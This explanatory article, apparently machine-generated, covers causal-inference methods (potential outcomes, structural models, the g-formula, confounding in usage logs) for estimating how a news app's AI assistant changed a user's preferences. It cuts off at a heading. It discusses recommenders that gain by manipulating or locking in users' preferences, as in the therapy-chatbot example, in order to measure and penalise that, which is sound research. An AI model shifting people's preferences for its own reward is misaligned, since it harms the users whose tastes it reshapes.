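# Estimating how a person's preferences would have changed without an AI system

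## The question and the concepts needed to state it

Many AI systems choose what people see, and what people see can change what they come to want. To measure how much a system changed a person's preferences, we have to compare the preferences they ended up with to those they would have had if the system had acted differently or had not been there. Nobody observes the second set, so it has to be estimated. This is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics and computer science that deals with the consequences of actions.

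Ruth has spent a year using a news app whose AI assistant may recommend political commentary, and she now prefers commentary to straight reporting. The question is what she would have preferred after a year with a plain chronological list of stories and no AI. She might still have come to prefer commentary, because there was an election that year and her brother kept sending her opinion columns. The sequence of preferences she would have had over the year with the list is her *counterfactual trajectory*, and the preference she would have had at the end of the year is one point on it. The list is the *baseline policy*, the behaviour that "without the AI" refers to, and a different baseline could give a different answer.

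Designers need to estimate how users' preferences would have developed without a system if they want that system to gain nothing by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a recommender can perform well by making people's tastes more predictable. They propose scoring the system as if its users' preferences had developed as they would have under some default action, which requires the designer to estimate those hypothetical preferences.

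Auditors need to estimate how users' preferences would have changed without a system before they can say how much the system changed those users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the shifts a recommender would induce before it launches and comparing them with the shifts users would undergo without it. They noted at the time that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

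Streaming companies face a commercial version of this question. A fan who checks an artist's new releases every week will play the new album with or without a recommendation, so that stream shouldn't be credited to the recommender. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) addresses this with "holdback" data, which sample what users do when they get no recommendation. But preferences, unlike streams, are not recorded in the log.

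### Potential outcomes

Let $A = 1$ if a reader gets the assistant and $A = 0$ if the reader gets the list. Let $Y = 1$ if the reader prefers commentary after a year, and $Y = 0$ otherwise. Each reader has two *potential outcomes*: $Y(1)$, the preference the reader would have after a year with the assistant, and $Y(0)$, the preference after a year with the list. The assistant's effect on Ruth is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. This is 1 if she would prefer commentary only with the assistant, 0 if her preference would be the same either way, and −1 if she would prefer commentary only with the list.

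Ruth had the assistant and prefers commentary, so $Y(1) = 1$ and her effect cannot be −1. Whether it is 0 or 1 depends on $Y(0)$, which nobody can observe. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and illustrated it with a similar case. A fourth-grader can spend the year on either a novel arithmetic programme or the standard one before taking a test, so only one of the two possible scores will exist.

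Holland describes two ways round the problem. The first is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off has, for practical purposes, seen both outcomes for the same room, provided the light wasn't already flickering by itself. The assumption works for lamps and laboratory equipment but not for Ruth, because if she switches to the list now, she will start that year having already used the assistant for a year.

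The other way is to estimate the average effect over a population, $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, instead of the effect on one individual. Some readers can provide information about the first term and other readers about the second. Most applied work uses this approach, and it is a good one, but the average effect on readers is a different quantity from the effect on Ruth.

The notation also makes explicit some conditions that ordinary talk leaves out. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to another cause, so "the assistant changed Ruth" is incomplete without "compared with the list". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out two more conditions: the treatment must come in a single version, and one person's outcome must not depend on what other people receive. Both are doubtful here. An assistant that recommends careful essays and one that recommends shouting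 matches are different treatments under one name. And if Ruth's brother has the assistant and forwards her what it finds, the AI also reaches her during her year with the "plain list".

### Structural causal models

Potential outcomes give the missing value a name without any account of where it comes from. A *structural causal model* adds the account. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, it has four parts: the variables of interest, a set of background variables or *noise terms*, a probability distribution over the noise, and one function for each variable of interest that produces its value from its causes and its noise. For the news app, three variables will do. Let $K = 1$ if the reader was already keen on politics at the start:

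$$K \leftarrow U_K, \qquad A \leftarrow f_A(K, U_A), \qquad Y \leftarrow f_Y(K, A, U_Y)$$

Each arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left, not the reverse. The noise terms $U_K$, $U_A$ and $U_Y$ stand for everything the model leaves out, such as the election, the brother and Ruth's temperament. Given values for the noise terms, the functions determine every other variable, so the model represents a person as a set of noise values. An intervention replaces one function with a constant. To find Ruth's $Y(0)$, we replace $f_A$ with $A \leftarrow 0$, keep her noise values the same, and recompute $Y$.

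In a fictional example, half of all readers are keen, and the app gives the assistant to 80% of the keen readers and 20% of the others. $U_Y$ works like resistance to commentary and is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other noise. A reader ends up preferring commentary if $U_Y$ falls below $0.2 + 0.4K + 0.1A$, so being keen raises the threshold by 0.4 and having the assistant raises it by 0.1.

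### Predicting, intervening, and asking about the same person

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The model above gives a different number at each level.

An association between having the assistant and preferring commentary helps predict a reader's preferences. After a year, 62% of readers who have the assistant prefer commentary. Keen readers make up 80% of this group, and 70% of them prefer commentary, compared with 30% of the rest. The same calculation gives 28% for readers with the list. An advertiser who only wants to guess what a reader likes can use this 34-point gap without adjustment.

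Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody changed the app. If every reader got the assistant, 50% would end up preferring commentary, compared with 40% if every reader got the list, so the assistant moves the average by 10 points. The other 24 points arise because the app gave the assistant mostly to people who were already likely to end up preferring commentary. This is called *confounding*, and it happens here because keenness is a common cause of the recommendation and the later preference.

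Confounding can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that doctors prescribe mainly to patients with a certain symptom, in a population where only people with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom. Among patients, 74% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did.

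Ruth's question is on the third level, because it combines what did happen to her with what would have happened under a different action. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, lay out Pearl's standard three-step procedure for such questions:

1. *Abduction*: use the evidence to infer the person's noise. Suppose Ruth was keen. She had the assistant and came to prefer commentary, so her $U_Y$ must lie below 0.7.
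2. *Action*: replace the function for $A$ with $A \leftarrow 0$.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the outcome. The threshold for a keen reader with the list is 0.6, and a number that is equally likely to be anywhere below 0.7 has a 6 in 7 chance of being below 0.6.

So there is an 86% chance that Ruth would have preferred commentary without the assistant, and a 14% chance that the assistant caused her preference. For a reader who wasn't keen but had the same year and the same result, the chance that the assistant caused the preference is one in three, even though the average effect is 10 points in both groups.

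Wang and colleagues give a starker example of how much the second and third levels can differ. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads and lose. Calling heads pays as much on average as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

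The calculation for Ruth was easy only because the model specified its functions, and nobody knows $f_Y$ for a real person. Wu and Wang point to a further assumption, that each person's potential outcome is a fixed quantity. Statisticians in the tradition of Philip Dawid treat it as random instead. In the toy model there is a definite answer, and the 86% reflects ignorance of Ruth's noise. If chance would also have affected her year with the list, there may be only a distribution of possible outcomes and no definite answer.

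### Identification and estimation

Suppose that an analyst has the app's logs and (generously) that the logs include each reader's preference at the end of the year. The logs contain $A$ and $Y$, but nobody recorded $K$. How much can the analyst learn about the assistant's average effect?

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which concerns how to learn from data, from identification analysis, which concerns what can be learned from data. Under its definition, a quantity is *identified* if it has the same value in every possible state of the world that the assumptions allow and that would have produced the observed data, where the data are taken to be unlimited in amount but only of the stated kind. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew this distinction in 1949 by supposing that the analyst knows the full probability distribution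 behind the observations and asking what would still be unknown.

A quantity is not identified if two models give the same data but different values of the quantity. Shpitser and Pearl (2007) state this test as a lemma in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. In a second model of the news app, the app assigns the assistant by coin toss, keenness plays no role, and a reader ends up preferring commentary if $U_Y$ falls below $0.28 + 0.34A$.

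| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who have the assistant | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer commentary, among readers with the assistant | 62% | 62% |
| Prefer commentary, among readers with the list | 28% | 28% |
| Would prefer commentary if everyone had the assistant | 50% | 62% |
| Would prefer commentary if everyone had the list | 40% | 28% |
| Average effect of the assistant | 10 points | 34 points |

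The logs contain only the first three rows, which match exactly. The margin of error on the 62% is about 13 points either way with a hundred readers, fifty in each group, and about 0.04 of a point with ten million. More data reduces this *estimation* error, but it doesn't help decide between 10 points and 34. Pearl writes that passive observation can't settle a question about interventions "regardless of how big the data".

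Better data would help, as Manski (2026) says of identification problems generally in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. If the app had recorded $K$, the analyst could compare keen readers only with other keen readers, and the rest only with the rest. This would give the right answer as long as there was no other common cause. If the company assigned the assistant by coin toss, the gap in the logs would be the average effect.

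Even without better data, the analyst can put limits on the average effect. Half the readers had the list, and 28% of them preferred commentary, which makes 14% of all readers. The data don't show what the other half would have preferred with the list. Anywhere from none to all of them could have preferred commentary, so the share who would prefer it if everyone had the list lies between 14% and 64%. Manski calls a quantity like this *partially identified*, because the data and the assumptions confine it to a range without fixing its value. The same reasoning puts the share under the assistant between 31% and 81%, and the average effect between −33 and +67 points, so the effect could be negative or positive. These ranges come from the missing outcomes, and more readers of the same kind would not narrow them.

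The same kind of gap separates the second and third levels. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models (in a precise mathematical sense), complete data from one level leave questions at the next level undetermined. An analyst could therefore know the result of every possible experiment on the app's readers and still not know what Ruth would have preferred.

Three problems make it hard to estimate how Ruth's preferences would have changed if she had spent the year with the list instead of the assistant. First, the assistant chooses each recommendation based on what she read before, so its actions and her later tastes share causes. Second, the analyst can't observe her preferences directly, and can infer them from her clicks only by assuming something about how people choose. Third, she lived that year only once, with the assistant, so the analyst has no observations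 of her year with the list.

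## Specifying the comparison: without which system, for whom, from what date

An analyst who wants to know what Ruth would have preferred without the assistant has to decide what she would have had in its place. It could be the plain list, a feed in random order, or a front page put together by human editors. The analyst also has to decide whether the question is about Ruth or about readers like her, and whether the comparison starts on the day she installed the app or today. More data can't settle these choices, because they determine what the analyst is trying to estimate.

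### Without which system

The most literal reading of "without the AI" is that the system does nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build their definition of influence on this reading. They describe a person at time $t$ by a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates the AI's actions. They assume that one of those actions is a "no-operation", and they call the policy that always takes it the *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. The *natural reward evolution* is the distribution of the states a person would pass through under that policy:

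$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $H$ is the number of time steps, and the name includes "reward" because each state has a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes as the person in that state would. A policy *influences* the person if it produces any other distribution. A change of any size counts, even one from 40% to 40.1%. But an assistant that turned some readers towards commentary and an equal number of similar readers away from it would not count as influencing anybody, because the distribution would stay the same.

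In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks items at random as their baseline. Their ideal baseline was an "omniscient" user who could see and process all the available content and so had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so random recommendations are a rough substitute. They serve no goal and don't give the user a skewed idea of what content exists. Carroll and colleagues call the preference changes that happen under random recommendations *natural preference shifts*.

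"Natural" is a generous word for this. Someone who reads a randomly chosen column every morning for a year has still had a year of columns. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they are shown, even random recommendations moved preferences. The simulated users in the 2022 paper also have to pick something from every set of items, so they can't put the phone down. (The paper concedes that this is unrealistic and suggests adding an option to choose nothing.)

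A third option is a default policy that the designer trusts. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, provided the designer can simulate how preferences would develop under it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, let the default depend on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but for an educational AI the right comparison may be a human tutor. An AI tutor that gets a pupil interested in chemistry has changed the pupil's preferences compared with no tuition, but may not have changed them compared with a good human tutor.

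The simplest baseline freezes preferences at their starting values. Farquhar and colleagues offer it as a fallback for when the designer can record those values and expects little change. The 2022 paper calls it "very crude", since people's preferences change anyway. A system that optimises for frozen preferences can also keep people's preferences from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call *lock-in*. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

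Some invented numbers show how much the answers can differ. As before, a reader ends up preferring commentary if $U_Y$ falls below a threshold. With the assistant, the threshold is 0.7 for keen readers and 0.3 for the rest. With the list, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose a random feed brings the thresholds closer together, to 0.55 and 0.35, because keen readers can no longer seek out columns and other readers come across more of them. The trusted default is a front page whose editors run few columns, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1. At the start of the year, 20% of readers preferred commentary, and Ruth was not one of them.

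| Baseline | Readers who would prefer commentary | Average effect of the assistant | Chance that Ruth would not have preferred commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant does nothing (plain list) | 40% | 10 points | 14% |
| Random feed | 45% | 5 points | 21% |
| Trusted default (editors' front page) | 30% | 20 points | 29% |
| Preferences frozen at the start | 20% | 30 points | 100% |

Using the random feed instead of the list as the comparison halves the average effect, but makes it more likely that the assistant caused Ruth's preference. If we assume her preferences would have stayed the same without the assistant, we attribute every change in them that year to the assistant, including the effects of the election and her brother's opinion columns.

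Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some kinds of content have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues (2024) list comparisons with reverse-chronological feeds (perhaps the most common), other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all, and note that the right choice is disputed. The decision at hand can often settle it. A company considering switching the assistant off should compare it with whatever it would release instead, which would not be a random feed.

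A baseline also isn't a standard of what is good for people. Kanwal and Tran point out that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing paths contain harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. If a man's gambling would have got worse without any AI, a system that helped him stop would rightly show a large effect on his preferences.

### When "no AI" does not name an alternative

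Asking what Ruth would have preferred after a year with no AI involves an *ill-defined* intervention, because "no AI" doesn't specify what she would have used instead of the assistant. If the company withdrew the assistant, some readers would go back to the list, some would put the same questions to another company's chatbot, and some would stop following the news. The treatment therefore has several versions, and $Y(\text{no AI})$ is not a single quantity. Setting $A$ to 0 avoids this problem because 0 stands for the list.

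The analyst can repair it in at least two ways. Let $B = 1$ if a reader uses a rival assistant and $B = 0$ if not, and let $Y(a, b)$ be the reader's preference when $A = a$ and $B = b$. The first way is to remove the app's assistant and let readers respond as they would. This gives $Y(0, B(0))$, where $B(0)$ is whether the reader would use a rival once the assistant was gone. The second is to also keep the reader from using a rival, which gives $Y(0, 0)$.

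After the removal, 47% of readers would prefer commentary if nobody would use the rival while they had the app's own assistant, 70% of both keen and other readers would switch to it on losing that assistant, and it would affect them in the same way as the app's assistant. That is 3 points fewer than with the assistant, compared with 10 points fewer if nobody can switch. A regulator deciding whether to ban this one product needs the 3-point figure, while someone who wants to know how AI assistants in general affect readers needs a figure closer to 10 points. A trial that withdraws only the app's assistant from some readers would measure the 3-point gap.

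Even $Y(0, 0)$ doesn't specify whether only Ruth goes without AI or everyone does. If only Ruth does, AI can still influence her through her brother and through columns that journalists may have used it to write. If nobody has AI, the news itself is different, and none of the readers in the app's logs have lived in a world without AI.

What counts as "the system" is also ambiguous within a single app. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions an AI chooses from the *interaction structure*, which is how the product's designers have it present information, frame options and ask for input. Turning off recommendations but keeping notifications removes the AI's choices and leaves much of the design in place.

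Carroll and colleagues concede that the inaction policy is hard to pin down in practice. They defend it as a tool for theoretical analysis and add that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. In one of their examples, a recommender can serve news or clickbait, and clickbait pleases users at first but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. Neither action amounts to doing nothing. They treat news as the no-operation because a recommender that ranks by upvotes would probably serve it, but they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If clickbait were the default, disillusionment would count as the natural evolution, and serving news would count as influence. Caution is sensible advice for a designer, but an auditor who has to report a number still needs to specify the alternative.

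### For whom

Suppose the analyst has chosen a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and the app actually used policy $\pi$. Let $\Theta_t(\pi)$ be the preferences a person would have in month $t$ under $\pi$, and let $\Theta(\pi)$ be the sequence of these preferences from the first month to the last. Ruth's counterfactual trajectory is $\Theta(\pi_0)$. Three quantities involve this sequence, and each needs different evidence.

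The *group distribution* is the spread of trajectories that a group $g$ would have if everyone in it had the baseline:

$$P(\Theta(\pi_0) = \theta \mid G = g)$$

In the original example with the list, 40% of all readers and 60% of keen readers would end the year preferring commentary. These figures cover only the end of the year. To learn how each reader's preferences change during the year, an analyst has to follow the same people over time, because a steady 40% could be the same readers every month or a different set each time. The natural reward evolution is a distribution for a group of people who start in the same state.

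Kanwal and Tran propose a coarser measure of influence, which is the distance between the average preferences under the two policies:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

If an assistant moved half of its readers to the left politically and the other half equally far to the right, it would score zero on this measure, even though it had changed everyone's views.

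The *personal trajectory* is the trajectory of one individual, given everything the analyst has observed about that person. If $H$ now stands for the person's record and $h$ for its contents, it is

$$P(\Theta(\pi_0) = \theta \mid H = h)$$

The estimate for one person is a distribution because the record leaves some uncertainty. The chance that Ruth would prefer commentary after a year with the list was 86%, compared with 60% for keen readers in general. Her figure is higher because her year with the assistant is evidence that her resistance to commentary is low. Defining a group by what readers were like at the start leaves out that evidence, however narrow the group is.

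The method that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 for what they call counterfactual preferences uses some of this evidence. It infers the person's state at the start from the whole record, then simulates forward from there under the new policy. With keenness as the only starting trait, the calculation is

$$\sum_k P(\Theta(\pi_0) = \theta \mid K = k)\; P(K = k \mid H = h)$$

For Ruth this gives 60% rather than 86%, because the simulation draws the year's chance events afresh instead of keeping her noise the same. When the method is used to say what would have happened to a particular person, it therefore replaces part of that person's history.

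The *return under baseline preferences* is what a system would earn if preferences had followed the baseline while everything else responded to the system as usual:

$$E\big[R(\pi, \Theta(\pi_0))\big]$$

Here $R(\pi, \theta)$ is the total reward $\pi$ would collect from someone whose preferences followed the path $\theta$. Farquhar and colleagues define it for one action at a time. Their $\mathcal{U}_{\pi, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}, a}$ is the return when the system takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, while the person's preferences $\mathbf{Z}$ develop as they would have after a default action $\bar a$.

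Suppose the app recommends a column to every reader at the end of the year and earns one point from each reader who prefers commentary. After readers have used the assistant for a year, the app earns an average of 0.5 points per reader. If the app instead scores the recommendation by the preferences readers would have had with the list, it earns 0.4, so it gains nothing from changing anyone's preferences.

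So far the group distribution is enough to work this out. Now suppose that a point is counted only for readers who still open the app, and that 60% of readers would still open it after a year with the assistant. The return is then the share of readers who would open the app after a year with the assistant *and* would prefer commentary after a year with the list. This is a *cross-world quantity*, because it combines the same person's outcomes under two incompatible interventions. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues includes a similar objective, which weights rewards by the distribution of preferences under inaction. It treats the two outcomes as independent, which here gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If all of the 40% who would prefer commentary with the list would also keep opening the app with the assistant, the true figure is 0.4.

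| Quantity | Notation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Group distribution | $P(\Theta(\pi_0) \mid G = g)$ | Preferences over time in a comparable group that had the baseline |
| Personal trajectory | $P(\Theta(\pi_0) \mid H = h)$ | The same, plus the person's own record under $\pi$ and an assumption about how one person's outcomes under the two policies are related |
| Return under baseline preferences | $E[R(\pi, \Theta(\pi_0))]$ | Preferences under the baseline, other outcomes (such as visits) under $\pi$, and an assumption about how the two go together in the same person |

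An experiment can provide the data in this table but, in general, not the assumptions.

### From what date

The analyst could ask what Ruth would prefer now if she had had the list from her first day, or what she will prefer a year from now if she switches to the list today. Carroll and colleagues treat these as separate problems and describe the first as a request to "turn back time". They explain that the old system has already shaped existing users, so a forecast that starts today misses that influence. The forecast's advantage is that somebody can check it by switching Ruth to the list and waiting. But if she still prefers commentary in a year, that won't show that the assistant had no effect, because it may have changed her permanently.

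A later start date is better for training a system. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues starts from the person's current state at each decision and projects how their preferences would develop from there. This keeps the comparison close to the person the system is serving. They contrast it with an earlier method whose comparison worlds drift away from the actual one after the start, which they blame for that method's poor results over many steps. But restarting the baseline makes every past change part of the starting point. Suppose the assistant adds one percentage point each month to the share of readers who prefer commentary, compared with a list that starts from wherever readers are that month, and suppose the changes last. Twelve monthly audits will each show a change of one point, while an audit that goes back to the first day will show a change of twelve.

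The date can change what a safety rule means. Kanwal and Tran want to limit how fast a system changes people, so they cap $\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0)$ at every step. That quantity is the whole gap that has opened since the baseline began, so the cap limits speed only if the baseline keeps restarting. If the cap is five points and the baseline restarts every month, the assistant never breaks the rule. If the baseline runs from the first day, the assistant breaks it in the sixth month, however slowly it got there.

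An auditor measuring a system's effect on people should start from their first use of it. A designer can reset the baseline at every decision but should also track the total change since first use. Even the first day is not a neutral starting point, because earlier recommenders may have shaped the tastes Ruth brought to the app.

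## Estimating from usage logs when the system responds to the user

After choosing a baseline, the analyst can look for evidence in the app's logs, which already exist, cover every reader, and record what the app recommended and what each reader did next. But the app chose its recommendations based on data about its readers, so the readers who got commentary differed from the others before any recommendation had an effect.

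In the earlier example, keenness on politics was a trait that readers brought with them and kept. A real reader's interest moves during the year, and the app helps to move it. A person's preferences, beliefs and moods at a given time make up their *user state*. Let $S_1$ be a reader's state in January and $S_2$ the state in July. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be 1 if the app recommends commentary in the first and second half of the year, and let $Y$ be 1 if the reader prefers commentary in December. In the causal graph, each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects:

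```
S1 -------> S2 -------> Y
  \        ^  \        ^
   v      /    v      /
     A1          A2
```

The pattern repeats for as long as the reader keeps using the app. The July state $S_2$ affects both the later recommendations $A_2$ and $Y$, so the analyst has to adjust for it to estimate the effect of $A_2$ on $Y$. But the earlier recommendations $A_1$ also affect $S_2$, so adjusting for it can hide their effect on $Y$.

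### One round of recommendations

Take July to December alone. Half the readers are curious about politics in July, and half are settled in their reading habits. The app recommends commentary to 80% of the curious readers and 20% of the settled ones. A reader's chance of preferring commentary in December is:

| | With recommendations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Settled | 0.5 | 0.3 |

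Recommendations add 0.20 to the share who prefer commentary among both curious readers and other readers, so the average effect is 0.20. In the logs, curious readers make up 80% of those who got recommendations, so the share of that group who prefer commentary is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Among readers who got none, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. The gap is 0.32, and confounding accounts for 0.12 of it. Confounding would increase if the app were better at finding curious readers. If it picked them out perfectly, the gap would be 0.40 and the effect would still be 0.20.

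On real platforms, the inflation can be much larger. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) concluded that a recommender for products such as ebooks and toys caused only about a quarter of the visits that came through its recommendations, and that the other visitors would have reached the product anyway.

If the logs show which users were curious, the analyst can correct the estimate for a single round by comparing users who were equally curious, as with keenness earlier.

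### Two rounds, and the g-formula

To extend the example to the whole year, suppose half the readers are curious in January and the app follows the same 80% and 20% rule in both halves of the year. A reader who is curious in January has a 0.9 chance of being curious in July with recommendations and a 0.5 chance without. For a settled reader, the chances are 0.5 and 0.1. With these numbers, half the readers are again curious in July, so the second half of the year is the same as the example above.

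If everyone got recommendations all year, 70% of readers would be curious in July, and 64% would prefer commentary in December (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64). If nobody got any, 30% would be curious in July, and 36% would prefer commentary in December (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36). A full year of recommendations therefore raises the share of readers who prefer commentary by 28 percentage points.

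This calculation is an instance of the *g-formula*, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986. For two steps it is

$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_{s_1}\sum_{s_2} E[Y \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2]\; P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\; P(s_1)$$

Read from right to left, the equation starts with the actual mix of readers' states in January, follows how those states develop under the first action $a_1$, and then gives how readers with that history turn out under the second action $a_2$. The logs could contain every term on the right-hand side.

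Ordinary regression gives the wrong estimate of the effect of a full year of recommendations. If the analyst regresses $Y$ on both actions and both states, which compares readers who were in the same state in July, the estimate is 0.20. This is 0.08 too low because the regression holds curiosity fixed, and so excludes what the early recommendations contributed by making settled readers curious. If the analyst leaves out the states, the confounding returns, and the gap between readers with recommendations all year and readers with none is 0.38.

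Adjusting for the July state can also create an association that wasn't there. A reader who is still settled after six months of recommended columns may well have a strong dislike of columnists. A reader who was recommended none could have stayed settled without that dislike. An analyst who compares them will therefore find that early recommendations seem to put people off commentary, even if the app had no information about the dislike. Statisticians call a variable like the July state a *collider*, because it is affected by two causes, here the recommendations and the dislike. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* describes the same difficulty in a diabetes trial, where a patient's blood sugar at a later visit depends on both the earlier treatment and unmeasured risk factors.

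These mistakes can hide an effect or make it appear reversed. In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) constructed a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people with known potential outcomes. Treating everyone at both time points would cut the risk of the outcome from 0.66 to 0.48. In the raw data, however, the risk is higher in the treated group (0.51) than in the untreated group (0.39). Adjusting for the intermediate state in the ordinary way gives 0.59 for both groups, as if the treatment had no effect, while the g-formula recovers the true risks of 0.66 and 0.48.

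### What the g-formula requires

The g-formula equals the true average only under certain conditions. One is consistency: the outcome in the log has to be the potential outcome for the actions the reader actually got. Another is *sequential ignorability*, which for two steps is

$$Y(a_1,a_2) \perp A_1 \mid S_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(a_1,a_2) \perp A_2 \mid S_1, A_1 = a_1, S_2$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among readers with the same history so far, knowing the app's next action must not help us predict what they would come to prefer under either course of action. The app can treat two such readers differently for any reason, as long as that reason is connected to their later preferences only through the app's action.

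The last condition is *overlap*, also called positivity. For a two-step setting, *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) states that each action must have a non-zero probability at each step, whatever the history. Otherwise, some of the averages in the formula are over groups that contain no readers.

A real history has far more than two states, so the analyst has to model how hundreds of variables change from month to month. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins developed alternative methods partly because of the "null paradox", in which errors in such models can make the estimated g-formula show an effect where there is none.

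### Why the system's own records can be enough

So far the analyst has needed to know who was curious, and curiosity is a hidden state. But it is hidden from the app too, which can respond only to what is in its database. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that unobserved confounding should in principle be impossible in a recommender, because all the information that leads to a recommendation is known.

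Suppose the app bases its recommendations only on whether a reader opened an opinion column in June, which 90% of curious readers and 10% of settled readers did. It recommends commentary to seven in eight of those who opened a column and one in eight of the rest, so 80% of curious readers and 20% of settled readers get the recommendation, as before. Suppose also, optimistically, that a survey records everyone's preference in December.

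An analyst who doesn't know which readers were curious can now compare readers with the same June record. Among those who opened a column, 68% of readers with recommendations prefer commentary in December, compared with 48% of readers without. Among the rest, the figures are 52% and 32%. Both gaps are 20 percentage points, which is the true effect of the recommendations. Curiosity still affects what readers prefer in December, but among readers with the same June record it is unrelated to who got recommendations.

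This is a real advantage over medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug because of how a patient looked that morning and write none of it down. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, apply the idea to a recommender that retrains after every round on all the recommendations and ratings so far. In their causal graph, the past affects the next recommendation only through the system's current estimate of everyone's tastes, $\hat\Theta_{s-1}$. If $R_s$ stands for the ratings at step $s$, and $do(A_s = a)$ means that somebody sets the recommendation to $a$, then

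$$P(R_s \mid do(A_s = a)) = \int P(R_s \mid A_s = a, \hat\Theta_{s-1})\, P(\hat\Theta_{s-1})\, d\hat\Theta_{s-1}$$

The system's estimates of people's tastes can be badly wrong without spoiling this. They only have to be the estimates that the system used.

The formula, however, identifies an effect on ratings. Krauth and colleagues treat a user's true preferences as a constant that affects every rating and is not affected by anything else. They say the method can accommodate preferences that vary over time, but their extension makes preferences depend on the date, not on what the system recommended. To use the same argument for changes in preference, an analyst needs records of preferences as well as of the system's inputs.

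### When the records fall short

Companies often discard inputs that their systems have used. In one of the simulations by Merkov and colleagues, a team runs a recommender that uses one feature of each user, then adds a second feature, and clicks go up. The team decides the second feature isn't worth the engineering cost and returns to using only the first, training the new model on the latest day's log. The second feature helped determine what each user saw in that log, but the new model ignores it, so its estimates are confounded and clicks fall. A day later, the latest log comes from a one-feature system again, and the problem disappears. It can last much longer if the company runs the two versions side by side and trains both on a shared log.

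The estimate suffers if the analyst is missing a feature for any period when the system used it, even a single week. The analyst can safely leave out features that affect users but that the system never used. The same problem of missing features arises when different teams build different parts of a system. In one of the paper's examples, one model predicts clicks and another predicts purchases after a click, each with its own set of features. The system acts on both predictions, so each team's data omit something that influenced the action.

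An analyst can draw the wrong conclusion from a log that shows no sign of a problem. Jeunen and London's *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) gives an example with two items. One pleases 70% of all users, while the other pleases everyone in a niche group and nobody else. If the niche group is 40% of users and the system gives each user the better item for them 90% of the time, the log will show that the niche item pleased 86% of the people who got it. An analyst who can't see which group each user belongs to would therefore recommend it to everybody, even though that would please only 40% of users and the other item would please 70%.

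A standard check on such estimates is whether the analyst's weights on the records average to one. Jeunen and London prove that estimates always pass this check when the analyst computes the weights from the same incomplete log. They call the absence of unobserved confounding "famously *untestable*" without further tools.

Even a company's own researchers have to rely on some unverified assumptions. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) assume that the relevant confounders are among the features that Spotify's recommender acts on. They trained a playlist model to ignore some of the misleading associations in Spotify's logs. It did about as well as the existing model on logged data, but listeners engaged with it substantially more in a live test on millions of users. So two models can perform equally well on logged data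 and still affect people differently.

#### Users choose when and what to ask

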